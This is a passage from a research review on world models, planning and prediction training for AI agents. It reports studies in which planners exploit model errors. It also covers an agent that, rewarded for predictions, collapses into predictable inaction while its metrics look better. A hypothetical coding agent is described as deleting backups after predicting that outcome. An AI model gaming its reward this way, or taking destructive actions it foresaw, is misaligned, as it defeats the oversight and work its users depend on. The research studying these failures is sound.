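Replanning limits the damage from prediction errors because each new plan starts from a fresh observation instead of accumulated predictions. It can't help if the first action was irreversible. Another remedy is to train the model on the situations that its planner's actions lead to. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) runs the planner's action sequences in a simulator and continues training the model on the resulting states. This requires a simulator accurate enough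 to serve as ground truth.

### Search selects for overestimates

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner will choose the plan that the model overrates most, on average by about 2.5. With 1,000 plans, the average rises to about 3.2. A model that is unbiased across all plans can therefore still badly overrate the plan that the agent executes.

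The problem is worse when some plans are less familiar than others. Suppose 90 familiar plans have a true value of 0 and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while 10 unfamiliar plans have a true value of −1 and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 1. The planner will choose an unfamiliar plan about two-thirds of the time, even though all of them are worse than the familiar ones.

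*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) compares a plan that scores well in a world model but fails when executed to an image optimized until a classifier mistakes it for a cat. Using published world models, Tian, Wen and Li executed the planner's current plan after every round of search. On Wall, a task where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

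Losses varied widely across 13 combinations of model, task and search method. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Restricting actions to the range of the training data reduced the losses on Wall to 37% but left them at 16% on a task with a cube, where the planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. On Wall, the predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones barely better than chance, so it was almost useless as a warning.

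Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a flaw in the data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but its recorded position changed by only one. The model learned both rates and predicted that each action would change the agent's position by half the true distance. Its validation loss looked normal, but the error led the planner to choose actions that were too large. Fine-tuning on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%.

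They also developed a check that doesn't require knowing about the flaw. A small network estimates the total movement command that would connect each pair of successive predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match the estimate. This raised success on Wall to 76%, and on the cube task from 64% to 79%. But for one planner that had rarely lost solved problems, the check lowered success from 67% to 52%.

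Replanning hides much of this weakness. When the agent could make a second plan and each search stopped after 10 rounds, the ordinary planner scored 88% on Wall and the planner with the check scored 89%. A high score with replanning is therefore poor evidence that an agent's first plan is sound, which matters because some tasks allow only one plan.

### Does better prediction mean better planning?

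If errors differ this much in their consequences, the average error may be a poor measure of how good the plans are. Developers train a model to predict and then use it to control, a problem that Nathan Lambert and colleagues called objective mismatch in 2020. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that this problem arises partly because a planner does not keep to the states in the recorded data.

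Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, continued training released versions of LeWorldModel to test whether planning success improved as prediction error fell. To express prediction error in physical units, they fitted a decoder to embeddings of real images, froze it, and applied it to the predicted embeddings. On Push-T, the first extra pass through the data cut the error by 32% and raised planning success by 4.4 percentage points. Across the next 15 checkpoints from three training runs, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. On TwoRoom, another task with a dividing wall and a door, training cut the error by 93%, but success fell by 0.7 percentage points.

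Push-T success stopped improving after the first pass even on problems that started in rarely recorded parts of the workspace, where it began at 80%, so overall success already being above 90% can't explain the plateau. Noise is the more serious limitation. Each evaluation used 50 problems, and an unchanged model scored anywhere from 58% to 84% on the cube task depending on the random seed. The 15 checkpoints also covered only a 15% range of error. So the study gives good reason not to rank models by small differences in prediction loss, but it doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant, since the first pass improved both accuracy and success.

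*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of seven, and the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions when the goal was far away.

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) investigated why planning fails with one of these models. It reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Compounding error does not explain the drop, because the planner looked only 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the model's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved.

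The fault lay in the score. The distance between embeddings rose with the real distance to the goal at first, levelled off after about 80 units, and fell slightly beyond 120. A planner could therefore lower its cost by moving away from the goal. Yet a linear readout could recover the agent's position from the same embedding almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. Singh kept the model and changed only the cost, and did the same with the weights that LeWorldModel's developers had released:

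| Cost that the planner minimizes | Distant goals reached, reproduced model | Distant goals reached, developers' model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned estimate of the steps needed | 98% | 34% |

The learned estimate was based on the number of steps between two images in recorded episodes. It tracked straight-line distance less well than the decoded position did, but it gave estimates about 24% higher for points on the other side of the wall, which an agent can reach only through the door. It did poorly with the developers' model because that model's predicted embeddings drifted from the real ones on which the estimate had mostly been accurate. A better score can therefore introduce new errors for the search to exploit.

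Singh's results come from a single simple environment, with one training run per model. Broader evidence also indicates that perfect prediction isn't enough. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced the learned model with the real simulator on 16 robot tasks to separate prediction errors from other limits. It concludes that a world model can guide planning only when the target lies near the end of the imagined trajectory.

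### Training the model on what the plan depends on

One response is to keep next-state prediction but also train the model on what determines whether a plan works. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for LeWorldModel in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, using a method called RC-aux. The model learns to predict several steps ahead from its own predictions, as it must during planning, and to estimate whether one state can be reached from another within a given number of steps.

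Reachability labels come from recorded episodes. If state B followed state A after eight steps, the pair is labeled reachable with a budget of ten steps and unreachable with a budget of five. The "unreachable" label can be wrong, since there may be a shorter route that nobody took. Training on both labels forces the model to use the budget rather than just learn which states occur in the same episode.

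Li and colleagues compared the parts with a model that received the same amount of extra training on the original objective. In this comparison the planner still used only the distance between embeddings:

| Extra training | Success on TwoRoom | Success on Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Original objective | 84.8% | 52.8% |
| Prediction several steps ahead | 86.4% | 69.6% |
| Reachability | 92.4% | 60.0% |
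| Both | 93.2% | 74.8% |

The method helped most where walls make straight-line distance misleading. In the main comparison, where the planner could also use the reachability estimates, the method beat continued training by 30.8 points on Wall, 9.2 on TwoRoom, 4.4 on Reacher (a two-joint arm) and 3.2 on the cube task. On Push-T, it scored 0.4 points lower.

Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, focus on physical precision. In a block-stacking task, success required the robot's hand to be within 2 centimetres of its target, but a linear readout of the embedding located the hand with a median error of 3.2 centimetres. The embedding distance barely distinguished plans that would succeed from plans that would narrowly fail. They added a loss that trained the embedding to encode the quantities in the success criterion, and discarded the extra readout after training.

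Over 2,000 paired trials per task, supervising every quantity in the criterion raised success by 5.05 points on stacking, 3.5 on Push-T and 3.4 on the cube task. It made no significant difference on a task with a coffee machine, though supervising only the object did help there. Supervising quantities outside the criterion had no significant effect. Supervising only part of the criterion could lower success. On stacking, a model trained to track only the hand improved by 5.9 points when only the hand had to move, but lost 8.2 when the robot also had to move a block. The size of these gains is uncertain, because five stacking models with different seeds and weights improved by between 1.35 and 11.35 points.

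The largest gain comes from a task in which the ordinary embedding left out essential information. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, simulated one ball that the agent controls and another that bounces by itself. LeWorldModel's embedding tracked the bouncing ball but encoded almost nothing about the controlled one, so planning succeeded 1.1% of the time for goals four steps away. Adding a loss based on the balls' positions and sizes raised this to 92.4%, although success was lower, at 62.1%, for goals eight steps away. On Push-T, where the original embedding was better, the same method improved success only from 91.2% to 95.2%.

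Yan and colleagues trained LeWorldModel's embedding to encode the robot's own position and how its joints moved between images. With little planner training, this raised success on the cube task from 80.7% to 95.0%, and success remained higher than without the change when the planner was trained more. The planner was a network that chose actions directly from the current and goal embeddings, without using the world model's predictions, so the result is evidence for a better representation rather than better predictions. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) also reports gains on four tasks from aligning embeddings with physical measurements.

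Cheung and He found no planning benefit from an extra loss, although it made the embedding reveal the physical state. The loss cut prediction error on TwoRoom by 92%, but a control that continued the original training for the same time cut it by 93%, so the improvement came from more training. Planning success with the extra loss differed from the control by −1.3 points on Push-T, +0.2 on TwoRoom and +0.9 on the cube task, all within the noise.

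More training can't explain all the positive results, since RC-aux beat a control of the same kind, and Hara and Suzuki trained both of their models for the same number of passes through the data. Part of the disagreement is probably due to low statistical power, since a gain of 4 or 5 points on TwoRoom and the cube task would fall within Cheung and He's margins of error. The results conflict more clearly on Push-T, but Cheung and He started from a trained model and supervised only the encoder, whereas Hara and Suzuki trained from scratch and supervised the predictor too.

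The starting embedding also matters. On TwoRoom, position was already easy to read out, so physical supervision could add little, while changing the score or teaching reachability helped a lot. With the bouncing balls, the embedding lacked the variable that the plan needed most. Extra supervision would plausibly help mainly when such a variable is missing, but nobody has yet tested this across all the methods under the same conditions. In 72 training runs, Min and colleagues found that several objectives improved how well models predicted the differences between actions on some tasks, but none produced a confirmed gain in planning over ordinary training of the same length.

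### Models that are right only about value

The opposite strategy is to stop asking for an accurate next state. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity should spend it on what planning needs. Let $v(s)$ be a number that says how good it is to be in state $s$. Many reinforcement learning methods improve such estimates with the Bellman update, which for a policy $\pi$ is

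$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

The Bellman update is the expected immediate reward $r$ plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by a factor $\gamma$. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions $v$, if they give the same updates for all of them, even if they predict completely different next states. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence underlies the success of systems such as MuZero, which plans in Go, chess and Atari games with a learned model.

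*VPFlow* (2026) compared a model trained to predict value along a rollout with one trained to predict the next embedding. The next-embedding model had lower prediction error but planned worse. On one task, its encoder collapsed to embeddings that were trivial to predict, and the agent never reached the goal. However, this model lacked the constraints that JEPAs use to prevent collapse, so the comparison is weak evidence against next-state prediction in general.

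Value-equivalent models can leave out aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task, which *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents as an advantage over classical model learning. This can be a serious disadvantage for safety, because the task may change. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route worth 10, on which it knocks over a vase half the time, or a slow route worth 8, which avoids the vase. If the vase doesn't affect the reward, a model that always predicts an intact vase is value equivalent to the real environment.

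If the owner later adds a penalty of 100 for a broken vase, the true value of the short route drops to −40. The model still predicts a value of 10, so the planner keeps choosing that route. Neither more search nor a perfectly specified penalty would help, because the model never predicts a broken vase. An accurate next-state model would predict that the short route breaks the vase half the time, and the planner could apply the new penalty immediately.

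Developers can reduce this risk by adding to the functions that the model has to get right. Expected values add up, so a model that is correct about both the value of deliveries and the number of broken vases is also correct about any weighted sum of them. The owner can then choose the penalty for broken vases after training. This works only for harms that someone listed beforehand, and the same limit applies to supervising the quantities in a success criterion. A next-state model may retain information about unlisted harms, but its loss gives a vase no more weight than a patch of wallpaper of the same size.

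## Where the gains from next-state training come from

Most language agents act without searching through predicted futures. Training such an agent to predict next states can therefore help only by changing the network that also chooses its actions. Many agents do complete more tasks after this training. But further training can also make an agent less repetitive or better at writing valid commands, and either change would raise its score even if it had learned nothing about the effects of its actions.

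### Ways to train an agent on observations

Much of the evidence comes from ALFWorld, the text-based household game that Song and Cai also used. An agent might have to heat an apple and put it in the garbage can. It types commands such as "open microwave 1", and the game returns a sentence or two describing the result.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains an agent to predict what the environment returns when it tries alternatives to an expert's actions, before training it to copy the expert. The paper reports that this raised success in ALFWorld from 78.1% to 82.8% on tasks like those in training, and from 64.1% to 70.3% on less familiar ones. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) repeated the comparison with new training runs, and average success rose only from 82.5% to 83.1%, which is within the margin of error.

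The same paper introduces RWML, which rewards an agent for accurate predictions before it learns to complete tasks. The agent sees a recorded situation and action and writes several predictions of the next observation. A separate model compares the embedding of each prediction with that of the true observation. A prediction earns a reward of 1 if the similarity is above 0.8, and 0 otherwise. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then makes predictions that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

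RWML raised a small model's success in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6% without any reward for completing tasks. Further training on task success raised this to 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for training on task success alone. On a customer-service benchmark, the corresponding gain was from 38.0% to 43.7%. Human judges who didn't know which model had written each prediction rated 67% of the trained model's ALFWorld predictions as correct, up from 11%.

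The results depend heavily on how the training scores predictions. When RWML's developers trained the model to reproduce the exact words of the same observations, success fell from 13.0% to 2.8%. When they had another language model grade the predictions, it gave full marks to the true but useless prediction that the next observation would "describe the contents of countertop 1".

*ECHO* (2026) adds prediction to reinforcement learning. A terminal agent's transcript contains both its commands and the terminal's replies, but ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model only on the commands. *ECHO* also trains the model to predict the replies, word by word, through an auxiliary loss. The replies are already in the transcript, so the method needs no extra data, judge or simulator.

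All these methods learn from whatever the environment returns, which may have little to do with the next decision. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AAWM, a method that lets the agent influence what it learns. In each situation, the agent lists three things it believes about the environment and three questions whose answers could change its next action. For example, it might ask whether a microwave has to be open before it can heat something. The method searches other recordings for relevant evidence, and a larger language model uses that evidence to correct the beliefs and answer the questions. The agent then trains on the resulting text.

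The table gives success rates after a short stage of imitation learning followed by reinforcement learning. Each figure is the average of three runs. WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Model size and test | No prediction training | Next-observation prediction | AAWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 74.0% | 76.8% | 83.1% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 59.4% | 67.2% | 73.4% |
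| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 84.6% | 86.7% | 90.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 70.6% | 73.2% | 76.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, next-observation prediction lowered the smaller model's success rate in ALFWorld from 12.0% to 3.1%, while AAWM raised it to 24.7%. This suggests that the choice of target matters, but the two sets of targets also came from different sources. The next-observation targets were the game's raw replies, whereas a 30-billion-parameter model wrote the AAWM targets, so some of the agent's gain may have come from a stronger model's advice. The WebShop comparison is fairer because the same large model also summarized the observations for the next-observation method.

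### Rewards for matching the wrong observation

Comparing an agent before and after training can't show whether correct predictions caused the improvement. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Xinyu Che, Hang Yan and colleagues tested this with placebo controls, which keep the form of a training signal but remove its content.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 recorded ALFWorld transitions in three ways. The first followed RWML and rewarded predictions that resembled the true next observation. The second rewarded predictions that resembled an observation from a different, randomly chosen transition. The third gave each prediction a reward of 0 or 1 by coin flip. None of the three rewarded the model for completing tasks.

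The researchers then had each model attempt every test task 64 times. In one version of the test, the prompt listed the actions available at each step, while in the other the agent had to write its own commands.

| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Single attempts that succeed, with list | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts, with list | Single attempts that succeed, no list | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts, no list |
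|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| True observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |

With the list, mismatched targets made the model's predictions much worse than before training, but still produced 89% of the gain in single-attempt success that true targets produced. Training on coin flips produced 73% of that gain. A developer who saw only the success rates could easily conclude that all three models had learned how the household works.

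Models trained on true targets still did better than those trained on mismatched targets in single attempts, which matters for an agent that gets only one try. But the difference was only 2.75 points, and it disappeared when each model had eight attempts. Chance could explain it, since Che and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and the three ALFWorld results for RWML in its original paper had a standard deviation of about 2 points. Che and colleagues found a similar difference with another training method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the next observation. Single-attempt success was 29.3% with true observations and 26.7% with mismatched ones.

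Without the list, true targets did worst of the three. But this version mainly tests whether an agent can write commands that the game accepts, since the untrained model failed to execute an action at 98% of its steps. The result therefore doesn't show that accurate foresight harms an agent. The failure rate fell to 65% with true targets and 50% with mismatched ones. It is unclear why true targets helped less.

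The models differed much more in what they learned in a second game, ScienceWorld. Prediction accuracy was 72% with true targets, 10% with mismatched ones and 37% without training. But single-attempt success stayed below 2% in every condition, so the game was too hard to show whether better predictions help.

#### What changed in the agents' behaviour

All three kinds of training made the agents less likely to get stuck. With the action list, the untrained agent spent 24.7% of its steps repeating a cycle of observations and actions. That share fell to 3.3% with true targets, 2.1% with mismatched ones and 1.9% with coin flips. Without the list, the share fell from 66.3% to 4.7% with coin flips and to no more than 11.2% with the other targets.

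After training, the agents also compared alternative actions more often before choosing one. With the list, they did so at 7.7% of steps before training, 12.3% after training on true targets, 9.7% after mismatched targets and 12.7% after coin flips. Without the list, the rates were 1.0%, 2.0%, 3.7% and 8.3%, in the same order. These figures are rougher than the success rates because a language model labelled only 300 steps per condition, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

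Che and colleagues compared the models at 710 fixed points in the game to see whether different predictions led to different choices. The model trained on true targets favoured the real next observation over a wrong one about 10,000 times more strongly (geometric mean) than the model trained on mismatched targets did. Yet after reasoning, the two models chose similar actions.

One of their examples helps explain how an agent can succeed with poor predictions. An agent trained on mismatched targets is standing at an open microwave with an apple. It predicts that the microwave won't heat the apple, considers the stove, then decides to try the microwave anyway. The apple heats up and the agent completes the task. In ALFWorld, a wrong prediction often wastes only a step or two, so willingness to try actions can make up for not knowing their effects.

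#### Why coin flips might help

A coin-flip reward raises the probability of a given response as often as it lowers it, so its direct effect averages out to zero. Something else in the training must explain the systematic gains. One possible cause is a small bonus for varied output in the training settings, which would fit the broader search for actions and the larger number of tasks solved in 64 attempts, but none of the experiments isolates that bonus. Rulin Shao and colleagues had also found earlier that rewards with little or no information about the right answer can improve language models' reasoning scores.

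The RWML paper addresses part of this objection with a control model, trained on the same data for the same time but rewarded only for using the correct output format. The control's success rate in ALFWorld was 15.1%, close to the untrained model's 13.0% and far below RWML's 32.6%. This is good evidence that practice with the prompts and better formatting don't explain the gain.

But this result doesn't rule out the effect seen with coin-flip rewards. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses. Once every response has the correct format, all the rewards are equal and no longer change the model. Coin-flip rewards still differ, so they keep changing it. Both results can therefore be right, although nobody has run both controls in the same experiment.

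Random updates don't account for the whole gain either. When Che and colleagues shuffled the usual rewards among the predictions in each group, single-attempt success with the list fell from 37.3% to 28.4% for true targets, and from 34.6% to 31.7% for mismatched ones. Rewarding the model for matching a real observation helped more than rewarding it at random, even when it was the wrong observation.

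Training with coin-flip rewards also helped a model that browses websites from screenshots. The share of 201 tasks it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 34.8% to 39.8%. This experiment had no condition with true targets, so it did not test whether correct content would have helped more.

### How a small prediction reward can take over

Under RWML, the model predicts the results of recorded actions, so it can't earn a higher reward by choosing actions whose results are easy to predict. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studies what happens when an agent is rewarded for its predictions while it acts.

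At each step in ALFWorld, the agent predicted where it would be, whether it would see any objects, and the state of a receptacle such as a drawer. A program checked the prediction and gave it a score $q_t$ between 0 and 1. The agent's prediction reward was its improvement over the previous step, multiplied by a small coefficient:

$$r_t = \lambda(q_t - q_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

Summed over an attempt, the intermediate scores cancel to leave $\lambda(q_T - q_0)$, which can't exceed 0.1, while completing the task earned 10. Even so, every run that kept this small reward throughout training with GRPO's standard normalization collapsed, except for runs in a synthetic game where agents hardly ever succeeded anyway.

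The reason is how GRPO converts rewards into advantages, the numbers that determine how strongly training reinforces each attempt. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose every attempt fails, and let $s_i$ be attempt $i$'s total improvement in prediction score. Its reward is $R_i = C + \lambda s_i$, where $C$ is the same for every failure. Subtracting the average removes $C$ and leaves $\lambda(s_i - \bar s)$. The standard deviation of the rewards is $\lambda\sigma_s$, where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the $s_i$. The advantage is therefore

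$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

The coefficient has cancelled. The table shows this for four attempts:

| Attempt | Total improvement $s_i$ | Reward if $\lambda = 0.1$ | Reward if $\lambda = 0.01$ | Advantage with either $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | −1.16 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.39 |
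| 4 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 1.16 |

If the fourth attempt had completed the task and earned another 10, its advantage would have been 1.50 and the others' about −0.50, so the prediction reward would have made almost no difference. The prediction reward determines the advantages only when the attempts don't differ in task success, which happens often when tasks are hard and the agent is weak.

The cancellation is approximate because GRPO adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation and Wang's agents also lost 0.1 for each invalid action. The coefficient still nearly cancels as long as the prediction rewards vary much more than these other terms. Wang tried coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the agent collapsed each time.

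Training was even more sensitive than the example suggests, because the software normalized individual steps rather than whole attempts. Gains and losses that cancel over an attempt still counted separately at each step. With up to 200 steps in a group, some advantages had magnitudes between 5 and 9.

The collapse is self-reinforcing. As the agent drifts towards familiar situations that it can predict, it completes fewer tasks. More groups then contain only failures, which gives the prediction reward more influence. In a run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose to 34% after 25 training steps and then fell to zero by step 85. By the end, the agent's predictions were always correct and every attempt ran to the 50-step limit.

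Wang replayed a collapsed agent based on a smaller model and compared it with a healthy one. The collapsed agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per attempt, against 4.6 for the healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, against 21%. But just 0.5% of its moves were invalid, against 17.3% for the healthy agent. A developer who monitored only prediction accuracy and valid commands would therefore have thought the agent was improving.

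The paper's title refers to a puzzle in neuroscience about why a creature that wants to minimize surprise doesn't just sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. In the paper, reinforcement learning produced an agent that did roughly that.

Once an agent had collapsed, Wang could not recover it. Removing the division by the standard deviation from one collapsed run left success at zero for another 50 training steps. Because no attempt succeeded, the task reward gave no direction for improvement. Removing the division from the start prevented collapse, but there was no sign that rewarding prediction helped. That agent completed 52.9% of tasks, compared with 57.9% for an agent trained the same way without any prediction reward. Three other reinforcement learning algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation of a small group also avoided collapse. The danger was therefore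 in a particular combination of reward and algorithm, and the result doesn't show that every reward for prediction is dangerous.

Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same size. On a small validation set, success ended at 23.4%, against 49.5% for ordinary training, although the agent never became completely stuck. Coin-flip rewards had helped in Che and colleagues' experiment, but they were used in a separate stage with no task reward. Wang's noise was present alongside the task reward and interfered with its effect on the agent's actions.

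### Auxiliary losses with meaningless targets

Wang next used the same predictions in an auxiliary loss, as *ECHO* does with terminal output. Wang left the task reward unchanged and also trained the model on the correct description of the next state. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average success over three runs from 44.1% to 59.5%.

Four controls tested where the gain came from. The first paired each situation with the correct description of a different step. The second kept the format of the descriptions but filled it with random words unrelated to the game, and the third used random words without the format. The fourth was longer training with no extra target. The table gives success on 140 games, where a dash means Wang reported no result on this test. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.

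| Extra training target | Seed 0 | Seed 42 | Seed 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| True description | 68.6% | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| Description from another step | 81.4% | 67.9% | – |
| Random words, same format | 87.1% | – | – |
| Random words, no format | 67.9% | – | – |
| None, but longer training | 48.6% | – | – |

At seed 0, the three meaningless targets averaged 78.8%, ten points above the true descriptions, but the missing entries make it hard to tell whether meaningless targets are better. On a smaller validation set that covers all three seeds, true descriptions averaged 60.9%, descriptions from other steps 61.8%, and random words in the same format 70.6%. These results are no evidence that correct content helped, but the apparent advantage of wrong descriptions may well be luck.

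The gain seems to require that the model have some text to learn. When Wang replaced the extra loss with random disturbances of the same size, success on the validation set was 43.2%, no better than with ordinary training. Learning arbitrary text may act as a regularizer, which keeps a model from settling too early into narrow behavior, but the experiments don't establish how it helps.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, true descriptions may have made training less stable than descriptions from other steps did. True descriptions led to complete collapse at two of three seeds and to 85.0% success at the third, while ordinary training reached 45.0%. Descriptions from other steps gave 79.3%, but Wang tried them with only one seed. If they carried the same two-in-three risk of collapse, a single run would avoid it a third of the time. Halving the weight of the true descriptions prevented collapse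 at one seed that had previously collapsed. The collapse happened without any prediction reward, so the cancelling coefficient can't explain it.

The benefit of the extra loss also varied between environments. On WebShop, training with true descriptions gave 63.0% with one seed and 46.0% with another, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training and 67.0% for training with descriptions from other steps.

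These experiments are a rather weak test of *ECHO*. Wang's descriptions covered only three simple features of the next state, whereas a terminal's reply may contain an error message, a list of files or the output of a program. A model could learn much more from predicting those. Still, the results show that a gain from an auxiliary loss isn't enough to conclude that the agent learned from what it was trained to predict.

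### What would show that content matters

Both audits used only models from Alibaba's Qwen family with at most 8 billion parameters, and compared true with false targets only in simulated text environments. Larger models might make better use of what they learn about an environment. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* offers some support for this, since its weakest model struggled to turn prediction training into better customer service, while two stronger ones improved substantially. But larger models may also know more to begin with, so they would gain less from learning to predict familiar events.

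Some evidence suggests that content can help. Che and colleagues cite a study by Prakhar Gupta and colleagues in which models learned to predict the state of a Rubik's cube. The more accurately the state could be read from a model's internal activity, the more the model gained from later reinforcement learning. The cube is a demanding test because each move has exact effects on many pieces, and trying more moves at random is unlikely to solve it.

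Another hint comes from a game that Wang built around hidden rules. A small model succeeded 10.7% of the time without prediction training and 34.3% when it earned rewards for predicting features that captured about half of the state's information, but the two runs used different normalization, which could explain part of the gap. With an auxiliary loss, true and shuffled descriptions again gave similar success rates, 17.1% and 15.0%.

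A stronger experiment would use an environment where ordinary expectations are wrong. For example, in a modified ALFWorld, certain appliances could destroy food when the agent heats it. A model could learn which appliances to avoid from true observations but not from mismatched ones. If the model trained on true observations completed more tasks over several seeds with the same amount of training, the content of the observations would be the most likely reason.

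Researchers could also train one model on true results for kitchen appliances and mismatched results for drawers and cabinets, and a second model on the reverse. A general benefit from extra training should help both models with both groups of objects. If learning the right effects matters, each model should do better with the objects whose true results it was trained on.

For safety, such tests should also count harmful actions, including those in attempts that eventually succeed. An agent that ruins two meals and then cooks a third may have the same success rate as one that foresees the problem. Restricting each agent to a single attempt and making some mistakes irreversible would reveal the difference. The small advantage of true targets in single attempts, if it is real, would also matter most under these conditions. The audits also leave open whether an agent benefits from consulting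 a prediction while deciding what to do.

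## Whether agents act on the futures they predict

An agent can predict well and still choose its actions some other way. Suppose a coding agent needs to free some disk space, and the obvious command would also delete the only backups. Its ability to predict could relate to its choice in four ways:

- Lookahead never requested: the agent runs the command without predicting its effects, although it could have done so.
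- Lookahead ignored: the agent writes that the command will delete the backups, then runs it anyway.
- Lookahead read but uninformative: the agent takes its prediction into account, but the prediction is wrong or repeats something the agent had already considered.
- Lookahead used: the agent predicts the loss and chooses a different command because of it.

A better world model would help an agent that uses inaccurate predictions, but not one that ignores its predictions or never makes any.

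### Tests for whether a prediction matters

Researchers have four main ways to tell these cases apart:

- They can fit choice models. Each model is a rule that turns the agent's predictions into a choice, and the rule that best matches the recorded choices is evidence of how the agent decides. The best rule on the list can still be wrong.
- They can delete a prediction, or swap it for one that belongs to another situation, and let the agent choose again. If the choice changes, the prediction affected it.
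- They can use placebo controls, which here means replacing the prediction with text of the same length or style that carries no information about the outcome. This separates the content of a prediction from the effect of having more to read. The placebo controls in the previous section changed what a model learned in training, whereas these change only what it reads before choosing.
- They can intervene on activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes an input. Overwriting some of them with values from another input shows whether the output depends on them. This also works for predictions that the agent never writes down.

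A simpler method is to train a probe to predict a future event from the activations. As with the linear readouts described earlier, success doesn't show that the network uses the information. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the number that will appear three steps later, although the model only has to add 2 each time. A probe may also detect a past cause of the future event. If a network stores the last word of a line of verse, a probe can learn to predict the rhyme from that word, whether or not the network has chosen a rhyme.

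### Agents that rarely ask for a simulation

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that work with images and text, giving each a world model as an optional tool. At each step, the agent could act or simulate an action first. The four agent tasks were crossing a frozen lake, navigating to a location, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In these tasks the simulator was a copy of the environment, so inaccurate predictions can't explain the results. The table shows six of the nine models.

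| Model | Attempts that used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse when they had the simulator, and only the two GPT-5 models did better, by one or two points. For questions about pictures, the tool was a video generator. GPT-5 never used it, and accuracy barely changed for any model.

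Making the agents simulate each action before taking it lowered success further, so the problem isn't just that they simulate too rarely. Qian and colleagues found that agents often got stuck in loops of planning without making progress. Part of the drop may occur because, in the procedure they describe, simulated steps count towards the same limit as real ones, which leaves fewer steps to finish the task. Attempts with more simulations also failed more often, but this is weak evidence that simulating does harm, because an agent is likely to simulate more when a task is going badly.

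### Written lookahead that doesn't change the move

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, often look ahead without a separate tool. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether this lookahead affects the models' choices. They had 27 language models play each other at four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, where players take turns placing a piece on any empty square and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is probably much rarer online than chess, so the models are less likely to be recalling positions from their training data.

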